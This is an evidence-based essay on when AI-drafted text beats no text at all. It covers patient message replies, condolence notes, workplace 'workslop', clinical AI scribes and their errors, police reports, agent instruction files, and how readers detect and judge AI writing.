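Patients mostly like what the models write. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) showed 1,455 members of a patient panel replies to imaginary messages about a repeat prescription, a side effect and a possible cancer. Doctors wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote the others, which doctors lightly corrected. Each reply was labelled as written by a human, labelled as written by AI, or left unlabelled, and some of the labels were false.

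On a five-point scale, the AI replies scored 0.30 points higher for satisfaction, 0.28 for usefulness and 0.43 for how cared for people felt, which one might expect machine drafting to reduce. The AI replies were longer and more detailed, which probably helped. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, a survey that also found higher satisfaction with AI replies, suggests that clinicians may score lower when their replies are extremely brief.

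However, a label naming AI as the author lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label. Replies with no label scored about the same as those with a human label, so readers probably assumed a human author. The penalty did not depend on who had written the text, so an honestly labelled AI reply would still have scored about 0.17 points above an honestly labelled doctor's reply. The penalty also did not clearly vary with the seriousness of the subject, even when the message concerned a possible cancer.

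The survey's participants were volunteers who imagined themselves as patients and did not have to live with the advice. Their satisfaction is also weak evidence of accuracy, since they could not check the advice. But the survey does show that warm wording can make strangers feel cared for, and that in a medical setting the feeling largely remains after they learn that a machine wrote the message. The result may not apply to messages from a friend, because patients already know that their doctor is busy, and they want an answer more than a personal gesture.

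### Apologies and sensitive messages

An apology should include some information, namely what the sender did wrong and what happens next. If a supplier has missed a delivery, a machine-written apology with the correct new date gives the customer most of what they need. But part of the value of an apology to a friend is that the sender has gone through the discomfort of facing what they did and finding words for it. If a model writes the apology, the sender avoids that discomfort, and the friend may reasonably wonder whether the sender has faced what they did.

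Breck (2026), in *I Don't Want to Read What You Didn't Write*, describes receiving a personal message about a sensitive topic from somebody who had evidently used AI to avoid giving offence. Breck found the message "impersonal, dispassionate, and disjointed". It contained all the right parts but made no sense as a whole, and Breck did not want to finish or answer it. Breck would have preferred the sender's own voice, even at the risk of clumsiness or offence, and argues that relationships depend on people taking such risks.

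The sender's caution therefore produced the result it was meant to prevent. A blunt message might have started an argument, but the two would at least have been talking. This is only one recipient's reaction, though, and Breck can describe only a message that was recognizably AI-written. Breck will have taken as sincere any messages that a model improved undetectably.

Breck does not object to AI in general. While writing an academic paper, Breck used it to check facts, find grammatical mistakes and simplify long sentences, and published the abstract it wrote without changes. People don't generally read an abstract to learn how the author feels. When Breck asked the model to write paragraphs for the body of the paper, the results were never worth keeping.

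The same division of work suits an apology. The sender can write it first and then ask a model whether it admits the fault plainly or shifts the blame with a phrase such as "if you felt hurt". The sender still chooses the words and faces the discomfort of writing them. This is also safer, because an apology written entirely by a model may admit to something that did not happen or include a promise that the sender will not keep.

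### Whether a machine-written condolence is better than silence

Suppose someone wants to write to a former colleague whose father has died, but cannot think what to say and after a week has sent nothing. They could ask a model for four kind sentences and send them within a minute.

One argument for sending AI-written condolence notes is that silence can do harm. Earlier examples gave having no text a value of zero, but a bereaved person may notice who has not written and take it as indifference. The sender's sympathy is also real, and the model only supplies the words. Sympathy cards have long done the same, and few people take offence at a printed verse by a stranger. The survey of patients suggests that the words themselves can make a reader feel cared for. Someone who is writing in a second language, or who finds any writing painful, might never send a note without this help.

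Sag (2026) points out in *The unwritten and the unread* that a personal letter can show care through the time and attention its author spent on it. The message is believable because time is scarce. A sympathy card works because nobody thinks the sender wrote the verse, and because the sender still had to choose, sign and post it. The objection to a machine-written note is that it comforts its reader partly by letting them believe something false about how it was written. If they realise this, the note may hurt more than silence would have, because a silent friend may not have heard the news, whereas a generated note shows that the friend had heard and spent only a minute responding.

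A model asked to write a warm condolence note may add a fond memory of the dead man, whom the sender never met. Unlike a patient or the reader of a lecture summary, the recipient is certain to recognize the error, so it will reveal that AI wrote the note but will not mislead anyone.

Some invented values make the disagreement more precise. Let silence be worth −2 to the bereaved person, a convincing machine-written note 4, and one that they recognise as machine-written −6. If *p* is the chance that they recognise it, the note is better than silence when

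4(1 − *p*) − 6*p* > −2

which is true as long as *p* is below 60%. On these figures the defender wins quite easily. But now let a single plain sentence of the sender's own, such as "I was so sorry to hear about your father", be worth 3. The machine-written note is better than that only if *p* is below 10%.

The premise that the alternative is no writing is weakest for personal messages. The alternative is usually a short message from the sender, because anyone who can type a request for a condolence note can type a sentence of condolence instead. Clumsy writing also does less harm here than anywhere else, and may even help, since an awkward sentence is evidence that the sender wrote it. Someone who doesn't speak the recipient's language can write the sentence in their own and have a model translate it, so the thought is still theirs.

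The arithmetic doesn't account for people who think it wrong to mislead a grieving friend, however unlikely the friend is to find out. They could still send a generated note if they disclosed its origin, for instance by adding that they hadn't known how to put it and had asked for help.

Experiments that compare machine-written notes only with handwritten ones can't show whether a machine-written note is better than none. Researchers would also need to include recipients who received nothing and recipients who received one plain line, then ask all of them some weeks later how they felt about the sender. Until someone does this, the claim that a machine-written note is better than none is plausible for people who would otherwise have sent nothing, provided they read the note and mean it. There are probably far fewer such people than people who think they can't find the words.

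## Routine documents at work and in public services

Minutes, clinical notes, incident reports and software documentation are useful if they are accurate and people can find them when they need them. Readers don't expect them to show feeling, so they suit machine writing better than condolence notes do. People also often put off writing them or never write them at all.

### Why records are missing or late

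The person who writes a record seldom benefits from it. Suppose a server fails, and the engineer who restarts it would need half an hour to write up the cause. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a colleague will face the same fault, and the report would then save that colleague two hours, the report would save colleagues 12 minutes on average. That is less than the time it takes to write the report by hand, but more than the five minutes it takes to check a draft that a model writes from the engineer's messages. Some reports are worth far more than half an hour because a repeat of the fault could hurt someone, but they still go unwritten when the engineer has other work and somebody else would get the benefit.

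Without minutes, a team may argue again about something it had already settled. Without documentation, a new programmer can spend days working out what one page could have explained. If a hospital patient's notes are missing, the next doctor may repeat a test or restart a drug that a colleague stopped for a good reason.

Doctors can't skip their notes, so the realistic alternative to an AI-written note is often one that a tired doctor writes late or in a hurry. American doctors spend about two hours on electronic records for every hour of direct patient care, according to *Beyond Time Saved*, and often continue for an hour or two in the evening. Emergency doctors see patients in quick succession and switch constantly between tasks. In a survey of nearly 1,400 of them, cited by *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, 31% said they spent more than six hours a week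 writing notes after hours. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* links heavy documentation demands to more errors and omissions, as clinicians rush or take shortcuts.

### Documents for the record and documents for action

Padding does much less harm in a filed record than in a message to colleagues. A message takes time from everyone who receives it, whether or not they need it, while a record takes time only from people who look for it, and they can usually search for the line they want. Errors may do more harm in a record, however. A colleague who receives a muddled report can ask the sender what it means, but by the time someone consults the minutes of an old meeting, the people who attended may have left or forgotten.

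The same text can serve as both a record and a message. Minutes in a shared folder are a record, but they become a message when software emails them to the whole department. A clinical note is a record that the next doctor acts on, so it has to be accurate and quick to read.

Surveys of AI use tend to mix the two kinds. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* reports that 32% of American workers said in March 2026 that they had used AI on the job to write communications, documentation or instructions, a category that covers both emails and manuals. Among people who had used AI at work in the previous week, most thought it had saved them time, and only 3% said it had made their work take longer. These figures cover gains to the people who use the tools, while the workslop surveys cover losses to the people who receive the results.

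### What the workslop surveys measured

The word "workslop" comes from Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*. The team, from Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp, surveyed 1,150 American desk workers in August and September 2025. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* reports that 40% had received workslop in the past month and spent an average of 1 hour 56 minutes dealing with each case. The researchers used these workers' salaries to estimate the cost at $186 a month.

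*Workslop* (Liebscher et al., 2026) reports a representative survey of 962 full-time desk workers in the United States, in which 52.7% said they had sent at least some workslop and 38% said they had received some. Recipients estimated that reading, discussing and repairing it took them about 3.4 hours a month, roughly 2% of a full-time job. De Fine Licht quotes slightly lower figures from the same research and adds that the question about receiving workslop covered the past month. Recipients named an average of 2.2 colleagues who had sent them some, about one in five of those they regularly worked with.

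*Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026), a later article on the survey of 1,150 people, reports that 53% admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low effort or low quality. Only one in ten said that half or more of it was. Axios had reported that 18% of AI users admitted sending such work, so the result seems to depend heavily on how the researchers count.

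BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"* puts the time spent on each case at 1 hour 51 minutes, "about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work themselves". The 20-minute difference is the survey figure most relevant to the "better than nothing" argument, but also the hardest to trace. The paper gives the number of people surveyed as 1,004 in its text and 1,150 in the note to its chart. Liebscher, who works for BetterUp, repeated the 20-minute figure in an interview with the journalist Katie Jacobs, again comparing it with the sender not using AI. Neither source explains the calculation. Recipients could not have measured how long they would have spent if the sender had done the work, so the figure presumably rests on their guesses.

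If the comparison is right, workslop seems less harmful than the headline suggests. Recipients would have spent about an hour and a half on work the sender had done without AI, so AI would account for less than a fifth of the time they spend on workslop. If the $186 covers all of that time, as it seems to, about $34 of it would be due to AI.

The surveys also compare AI-written work with human work and don't cover what would have happened if the sender had sent nothing. Without the document, a recipient might have saved the whole two hours because nobody needed it, or might have spent three hours doing the task alone. The questions were only about unhelpful work, so the surveys leave out AI-written documents that served their purpose. All the figures are self-reported, and respondents had to judge both whether the work was bad and whether a machine had written it. Axios points out that employees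 were producing poor memos and slides well before AI.

The surveys are more informative about why people send workslop. Sending it was more common among people who trusted AI highly, had little say in how they used it, worked for employers who encouraged it, or did not feel safe admitting to problems. In the earlier survey, 41% said their leaders had urged them to use AI without giving detailed instructions. Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock argue that overstretched employees then use it partly for show. When someone generates a report to prove that they use AI, premise 1 holds because nobody would otherwise have written the report, but premise 2 fails because nobody had a use for it.

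Documents that people act on also need checking, and many don't get it. In *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. They also describe how the consulting firm Deloitte Australia apologised for several AI-generated errors in an A$440,000 report for the Australian government. The client had paid for expert work, so being better than no report was not enough.

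### Clinical notes

The evidence is strongest for clinical notes, because researchers have tested AI-drafted notes in randomised trials. An "AI scribe" records the conversation between doctor and patient, transcribes it and drafts a note, which the doctor edits and signs.

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to their usual methods. After two months, doctors with Nabla had cut their writing time by 9.5% compared with the control group, while those with DAX showed no clear change. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the average time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla and by 18 seconds in the control group, so Nabla probably saved about 23 seconds per note. Doctors used the scribes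 in only about three visits in ten, so the saving on the notes Nabla drafted may have been larger.

A second trial, at the University of Wisconsin's health system, found a bigger effect. It gave 66 clinicians access to a scribe on three different dates and compared those who had it with those still waiting. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that time spent on notes fell by 21 minutes and after-hours work by 30 minutes. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports the saving on notes as a daily figure and adds that note quality did not fall.

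Larger but non-randomised evidence falls in between. Across five American academic health systems, 1,809 clinicians who used AI scribes spent about 16 minutes less on documentation per eight-hour shift than colleagues who did not, according to MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the 'modest savings' chapter* (2026). Their total time in the record system fell by only 13.4 minutes, and their after-hours work did not fall significantly. These savings are far smaller than those in the simulation reported in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, where documentation fell from 36.3% to 11.2% of visit time. Visits in real clinics are messier, and doctors there use the tool only some of the time.

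Doctors' sense of strain improved more than the time they saved would suggest. In the trial by Lukac and colleagues, scores for the burden of the work fell by 32 to 40 points on a 400-point scale, although the result for Nabla could have been due to chance. Burnout fell by 20% in Wisconsin. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the study of five health systems, told RheumNow that the modest time savings were unlikely to explain the whole fall in burnout found by earlier research. Clinicians often say that the software lets them look at the patient instead of the keyboard. But they knew whether they had the tool, which may have influenced their answers.

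Scribes may also help clinicians finish notes sooner. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, clinicians who used one completed more of their visit records on the same day, and were less likely to say that a record was still open because of an unfinished note. Some were delighted, while one found the tool "far less time-saving than I had anticipated". A note finished the same afternoon can help a colleague who sees the patient the next morning, but measures of the doctor's time don't include this benefit.

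### Errors in clinical notes

AI drafts of clinical notes can contain serious errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors at the University of California, Davis, assessed 356 drafts of notes on their own visits in the summer of 2024. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented content in 11.5%, and real remarks that the software had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. In 5.3% of the drafts, at least one error could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which the doctor had not proposed. Another wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes.

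The number of such errors that reach the final record depends on the doctor. In a partly separate sample of 960 notes, doctors left 14.9% unedited. Some changed about 2% of the words on average, and others nearly 70%. If serious errors were equally common in the unedited notes, about 0.8% of all notes would contain a serious error and go unedited. That is a low estimate of how many errors survive, because a doctor can edit a note and still miss the mistake. If doctors missed two-thirds of the errors, as they did in the small experiment on replies to patients, 3.5% of notes would enter the record with a serious error.

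Strange mistakes may be less dangerous than plausible ones. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch cardiology clinic that found its software had turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg* ("plant care"), an error no doctor is likely to act on. The clinic also caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft about a heart patient who had mentioned having cancer. That line reads like something a doctor might have written, although advice on chemotherapy was outside the cardiologist's role.

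Carefully written human notes are better than unedited AI notes. In a Veterans Health Administration study, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that raters who did not know who had written each note scored the human notes higher for every visit. The gap was widest for a case of acute back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, according to The Hospitalist. Some recordings were deliberately difficult. According to NEJM Clinician, speakers had accents in two visits, both people wore masks in one, and one was noisy.

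The clinicians in that study were writing for an evaluation, with no patients waiting, and ordinary notes can be worse. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* reports that existing intensive care documentation very often omits data. Comparisons in working hospitals are less one-sided. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of 710 emergency visits in which AI notes for adults were about as good as those of human scribes, who are employed to take notes for doctors. The AI notes for children were worse, and doctors using the software spent more time on their notes.

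The Veterans study shows that a draft should not go into the record unread, while the Wisconsin trial suggests that AI drafts can be as good as the usual notes once doctors have edited them. In each of these studies, the alternative to an AI note was a note written by a person, so none tested whether an AI note is better than no note. The results support using AI only to relieve doctors who would have written the note anyway.

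### Police reports and social work

Prosecutors, judges and defence lawyers rely on police reports. Draft One, from the body-camera company Axon, drafts these reports from body-camera audio and leaves gaps for the officer to fill in. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial with police officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, found that it did not make report writing faster. As with doctors' replies, reading and correcting the draft can take up the time saved on typing.

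A police report is evidence of what the officer remembers, but an officer who reads a fluent draft first may adopt the draft's account of events. The draft also leaves out anything silent, such as a gesture. In Heber City, Utah, software wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, apparently because a Disney film was playing in the background. That error, like the Dutch "plant care", was easy to catch, but a remark attributed to the wrong person in a noisy room would be much harder to spot.

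Lawmakers have responded mainly with disclosure rules. A 2025 Utah law requires police to state when a report contains AI-generated text and the officer to certify the report's accuracy. A California law that took effect in January 2026 also requires police to keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report, so a defence lawyer can compare the two and ask the officer about any differences. This is a more useful safeguard than a label alone, which doesn't show which sentences need checking. The prosecutor's office in King County, which includes Seattle, went further in 2024 and told police it would not accept AI-drafted narratives.

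Social workers in Britain use similar software to record visits and draft assessments. *Scribe and Prejudice?* (2026), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, drew on interviews with social workers who used the software. Many valued the time it saved and the chance to give people their full attention. But some had found invented or distorted content. One draft wrongly suggested that a person had thoughts of suicide, an error that could change a council's decisions about a family.

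The person a record describes did not choose the software and may not see the record for years. Adults who grew up in care sometimes request their files to find out why they were taken from their parents. A false file gives them a wrong explanation instead of none, often after everyone who could correct it has moved on. For them, a short note in a social worker's own words may well be worth more than a long, polished assessment.

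### A direct test with machine readers

One experiment compares machine-written text with no text, but its readers are coding agents, which are language models that can search a software project, edit its files and run tests. Developers often give these agents an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md, that describes how the project works. Many agents can write this file themselves, and their makers recommend having them do so.

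In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four AI agents 138 real programming tasks from 12 projects whose developers had provided an instruction file. Each agent tried each task with no file, with a machine-written file and with the developers' own file. An attempt succeeded if the changed program passed all the tests. The averages below are calculated from the individual agents' results.

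| Instruction file | Tasks solved | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | $0.46 |
| Machine-written | 57.8% | $0.56 |
| Written by the developers | 62.0% | $0.55 |

Neither kind of file made a statistically significant difference compared with no file, but the developers' files did significantly better than the machine-written ones. The extra cost was also significant. On 300 further tasks from popular projects, machine-written files again raised the cost, by 20%, and had no clear effect on success.

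The agents did act on the files. They used a particular software tool 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the project. Most of the machine-written files contained an overview of the project, but the overviews did not help the agents find the relevant code sooner. One agent spent time searching for the file and rereading it, although it already had the contents. In the earlier formula, *c* rose while *b* stayed near zero.

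Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that the machine-written files mostly repeated the projects' other documentation, so they deleted that documentation and ran three of the agents again. The machine-written files then raised the success rate by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' own files. They were somewhat useful, but only when good documentation was missing, which is consistent with the "better than nothing" argument.

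The test favors the machine-written files because the models wrote them before the researchers deleted the documentation, so the files could preserve information from it. In a project that never had documentation, a model would have only the code to work from. The gain is also small, and the agents date from late 2025. Human readers might gain more, since an overview can orient a newcomer who can't scan hundreds of files in a minute, but they would also tire of padding. The result still supports generating documentation only for projects that have none.

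### Design documents that list everything

Human readers complain of much the same redundancy. Breck describes colleagues who build something with AI and then have AI summarise it in a "design document". Such a document is normally written before the work begins, so that others can question the plan. A summary written afterwards gives them exhausting detail but little to decide, and its author grows impatient when they don't engage with it.

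Breck has the same objection to AI-written summaries of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague has to review. The summaries list what the author changed, split, merged and tested, but don't explain why the change is worth making, how risky or urgent it is, or which part the reviewer should look at. Breck thinks authors don't notice this problem because they supplied the material and followed the conversation with the model, so they can skim its output and pick out what matters. A colleague who was not there has to consider every line.

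An imperfect record can still be searched. Someone trying to find out two years later when a setting changed will be glad of a summary that mentions it, even if the rest is tedious, and may have a model to search and condense it. This is a strong argument for imperfect minutes when nobody else took notes, because a search for "payment test" will find the decision to move the software release whether the minutes are padded or well written.

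The reply is much weaker for pull requests. Programmers' tools already keep an exact history of every change, and a model can list the changes from it at any time. But the author may be the only person who knows the reason for a change, and no later search can recover it if the author never wrote it down. One sentence such as "customers in Japan could not pay" would help a future reader more than two pages of accurate detail, and the author could write it in less time than it takes to check those pages.

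A searchable archive returns false records as well as true ones. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* reports Holweg and Davenport's argument that errors and low-effort AI work accumulate in an organisation until its staff stop trusting internal documents. Accurate records then lose value too, because readers have to check every record. An organisation can reduce this risk by keeping the recording or log beside each summary and marking the summaries that a person has checked. Someone who doubts an entry can then check it against the source, which most handwritten minutes did not allow.

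## How readers judge machine-written text

A text can only help people who read it, and many people stop reading when they suspect that a model wrote it. How much this matters depends on whether readers can recognise machine-written text, whether they like it when they don't know its origin, and how their opinion changes when they learn it. The evidence differs on each point. For example, readers who prefer an AI-written passage in a blind test may still rate it lower once they see it labelled as AI-written.

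### Whether readers can tell

Most people are poor at recognising AI-written text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. Only two of the 24 results for text were clearly better than guessing. In one, Hungarian readers identified the author of narrative texts correctly 66% of the time. In the other, people chatting by text were right 85% of the time if the researchers had warned them that their partner might be an AI, but only 52% of the time otherwise. For texts such as application statements and academic manuscripts, average accuracy was 58%.

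"Two out of 24" slightly understates readers' ability. Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of people judging, so very small studies could not count as clearly better than guessing, however well their judges did. This excluded a study in which two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy programme spotted AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. But readers also could not tell human from machine text in a much larger study, *Can Humans Tell?* (2026). In it, 1,054 people judged pieces of news, and their scores for the two kinds of text differed by only 0.04 standard deviations. Readers rated text from even small models that anyone can download no differently from GPT-4o's.

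People who often write with chatbots can be far better at recognising AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to judge 300 English non-fiction articles, half of them AI-generated. A majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one article. Four people who never used chatbots for writing judged 60 of the articles. They labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5.

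The frequent AI users looked for words that models overuse, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", and for formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The others suspected any unusual word or neutral tone. They also expected AI to make more grammatical mistakes than human writers, but it makes fewer.

Five people are a small sample, and Russell and colleagues chose four of them because their backgrounds resembled that of an early participant who had done extremely well. The vote also hides individual failures. One of the five caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, the newest model in the test, and none of the articles it wrote when the researchers had instructed it to sound more human. All the models date from 2024, and newer ones may write differently.

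Practice probably explains much of the frequent users' success. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of texts and had to say which one a person had written. Those told after each pair whether they were right became more accurate and better at recognizing when they were unsure. People who edit chatbot drafts every day get similar practice, because they know where the text came from.

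A writer therefore can't be sure whether readers will notice that a model wrote the text. A landlord may not realise that a model wrote a tenant's complaint, while colleagues who use the same chatbot all day may recognise its style in the first line of the minutes.

### What readers prefer when they do not know

The most detailed blind comparison concerns literary prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, including 20 sample passages by each author. Readers then saw an unlabelled pair of passages, one human and one AI, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they chose the one closer to the author's style.

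The judges were the same 28 writers, who never assessed their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. The researchers then repeated the test with versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned (trained further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage. The percentages before fine-tuning are calculated from the study's odds ratios.

| Judgement | Readers | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
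|---|---|---|---|
| Better written | Trained writers | about 27% | 58% |
| Better written | General readers | about 57% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style | Trained writers | about 29% | 74% |
| Closer to the author's style | General readers | about 51% | 80% |

The published odds ratios look more dramatic than the percentages. Each is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one, so a 58% to 42% split gives about 1.9. For writing quality, the ratio rose from 0.13 to 1.87 among the trained writers and from 1.82 to 5.42 among the general readers.

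Before fine-tuning, the trained writers were much less likely to choose a passage that an AI detector had confidently identified as AI-written, partly because of its density of clichés. General readers did not mind such passages. After fine-tuning, the detector recognised only 3% of the AI passages, down from 97%, and the trained writers came to prefer them too. General readers also disagreed widely among themselves about quality, so their average preference is a poor predictor of what any one of them would enjoy.

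A larger but less controlled test gave a similar result. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 people took a *New York Times* quiz comparing human and AI passages, and that 54% preferred the AI writing. FlowingData (2026), a site about data and statistics, notes that the quiz used short, isolated passages and suggests that longer ones would probably favour human writers. The same caution applies to 450-word passages.

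These results weaken the claim that ordinary readers find AI prose unpleasant in itself. They are less useful for judging minutes or lecture summaries, because readers chose the passage they thought better written and did not need to rely on its facts. The results before fine-tuning are more relevant here, since someone with no time to write minutes is unlikely to fine-tune a model.

### What changes when readers are told

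People usually rate a text lower when they believe that AI wrote it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. Readers gave creative writing lower ratings if they thought a model had written it or helped to write it, partly because it seemed less authentic. The University of Michigan's Ross School of Business puts the average drop at 6.2%, so a story that would have scored 5 out of 7 would score about 4.7.

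Labels also affect how readers judge news. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. Readers took the label to mean that AI had done the whole job, not that the headline was false, so a label that says what a person checked might have a smaller effect.

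At work, readers' lower opinion of the writer may matter more than their lower opinion of the text. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) cites several studies in which readers trusted an author less after learning that AI had contributed, although the quality of the text had not changed. People who know little about AI may see its use as a sign of incompetence or laziness, while those who know more tend to see it as practical. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 further experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosure reduced trust even among people who already suspected AI use.

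Not every study finds that readers penalise text labelled as AI-written. *Know Your Author* (2026) gave people the same short stories with different labels, and the labels did not reliably change the ratings. Readers still assumed that an AI-labelled story had taken far less time to write and refine. Those who disliked AI were less willing to recommend an AI-labelled story, while those who viewed AI favourably showed little or no penalty. The study was too small to rule out a penalty of a few per cent.

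In the survey of patients, too, the AI replies' better content raised satisfaction by more than the label lowered it. A useful text should therefore keep most of its value after disclosure, at least for people who read it. But participants in such experiments have agreed to read the text, so their ratings are weak evidence of how many people would close the page when they saw the label and get nothing from the text.

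Disclosure is one of Wheeler's conditions for defending AI writing, but the penalty for disclosing gives writers a reason not to do it. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) found that readers were more likely than writers to think disclosure necessary. The gap widened when the writer had used AI with little deliberate intention, because readers then thought disclosure more necessary and writers thought it less so. This suggests that the most careless texts are among the least likely to be labelled.

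Making disclosure compulsory does not fully solve this problem. In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) modelled a platform where viewers discount labelled content and the detector misses some AI use. Creators weigh the loss from a label against the risk of a penalty for hiding AI use. In the model, compulsory labels benefit the platform only when AI content is moderately good and saves a moderate amount of money. When the content is poor, the rule mainly discourages AI use, and when it is very good, the label puts viewers off work they would have valued.

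### Which posts get more engagement

Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, studied how people respond to AI-assisted posts outside an experiment. Leaving out anything shorter than 50 words, they gathered 995,629 public posts that 420,288 people had put on LinkedIn from June 2025 to February 2026. The AI detector EditLens scored each post from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI had written or edited it. The researchers measured engagement by counting comments and reactions such as likes.

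Popular authors get more reactions whatever they write, so the main analysis compared each post with others by the same author. It covered 559,149 posts by 106,968 people and controlled for the month, the day of the week and the author's number of followers. Each 0.1 increase in a post's AI score was associated with 1.5% more engagement, or about one more reaction or comment for the median post, which had 76.

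A rise of 0.1 is most of the difference between LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT, which had an average score of 0.39, and recent ones, which averaged 0.50. The detector is imperfect, since it classified 6.6% of the older posts as "AI-generated".

Wu and colleagues looked at ten features of the posts to explain the extra engagement. A post that scored 0.1 higher was 3% longer, about 12% less likely to contain a link, and more likely to ask readers to comment, share or follow. All of these differences are associated with more engagement. A post twice as long as the same author's other posts got 24% more engagement, while a post with a link got 17% less.

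The ten features accounted for 92.4% of the association between AI writing and engagement. Length contributed 59.9 percentage points, links contributed 34.0, and requests (including questions at the end of a post) contributed 4.8. Formatting and sentiment slightly reduced the total. After the researchers controlled for all ten features, the AI score was not clearly associated with total engagement, though posts with higher scores still got slightly more comments. So there is little sign that readers preferred the wording itself. An author could probably have got much the same response by writing a longer post by hand and leaving out the link.

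Comparisons between different authors are less favourable to AI. Among posts of equal length, those with a score 0.1 higher got about 3% less engagement, or 2.6% less after the researchers also controlled for followers, links, sentiment, date and topic. Heavy users of AI may simply be less popular authors, so comparing posts by the same author is a better guide to what AI adds.

Wu and colleagues also compared the first and second halves of 44,936 authors' posting histories. Authors whose average AI score rose by at least 0.1 got 5.6% more engagement per post in the second half, while those whose score fell by at least that much got 6.4% less. Authors whose scores rose also posted 10.7% more often and wrote 22.8% more words in total. This doesn't prove that AI caused the changes, because an author who starts to care more about attracting attention may use AI, write more and ask for more comments.

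### Why engagement is not value to the reader

Reactions and comments show that some people responded to a post, but not whether it was worth everyone's time. One post in the study promised to send readers something if they commented with the word "TRUST". Readers had to comment to get the offer, so their comments don't show whether the post was useful. Requests for comments were associated with about 60% more comments.

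When an academic posts about a new finding, the link to the paper may be the most useful part, especially for a reader who wants to check the claim. But someone who follows the link may never come back to press "like", so removing it may increase engagement while making the post less useful.

Longer posts also take more of every reader's time, including those who don't react. The median post has 133 words, and doubling it adds about half a minute of reading. If 2,000 people read the longer post to the end, they spend about 18 more hours on it in total. The author gets about 18 more reactions, at the rate Wu and colleagues found. The extra reading time could be worthwhile if the added words are informative, but reaction counts don't measure that.

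An experiment that asked readers directly found that AI increased quantity and often lowered quality. Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, put 680 Americans into groups of five to discuss cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, while others had one of four tools, such as a chatbot or suggested replies. All four tools made comments longer, and the chatbot raised the average from 19 words to 29.

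None of the tools improved readers' opinion of the discussion. Compared with people in groups without AI, those in groups with the chatbot or AI-written conversation starters found the comments less informative and lower in quality. All four tools led to more dislikes, although suggested replies also led to more "love" reactions. Only about one in seven comments in the chatbot groups had wording in common with the chatbot's answers, so AI may have changed the discussion mostly through the ideas and phrases people took from it.

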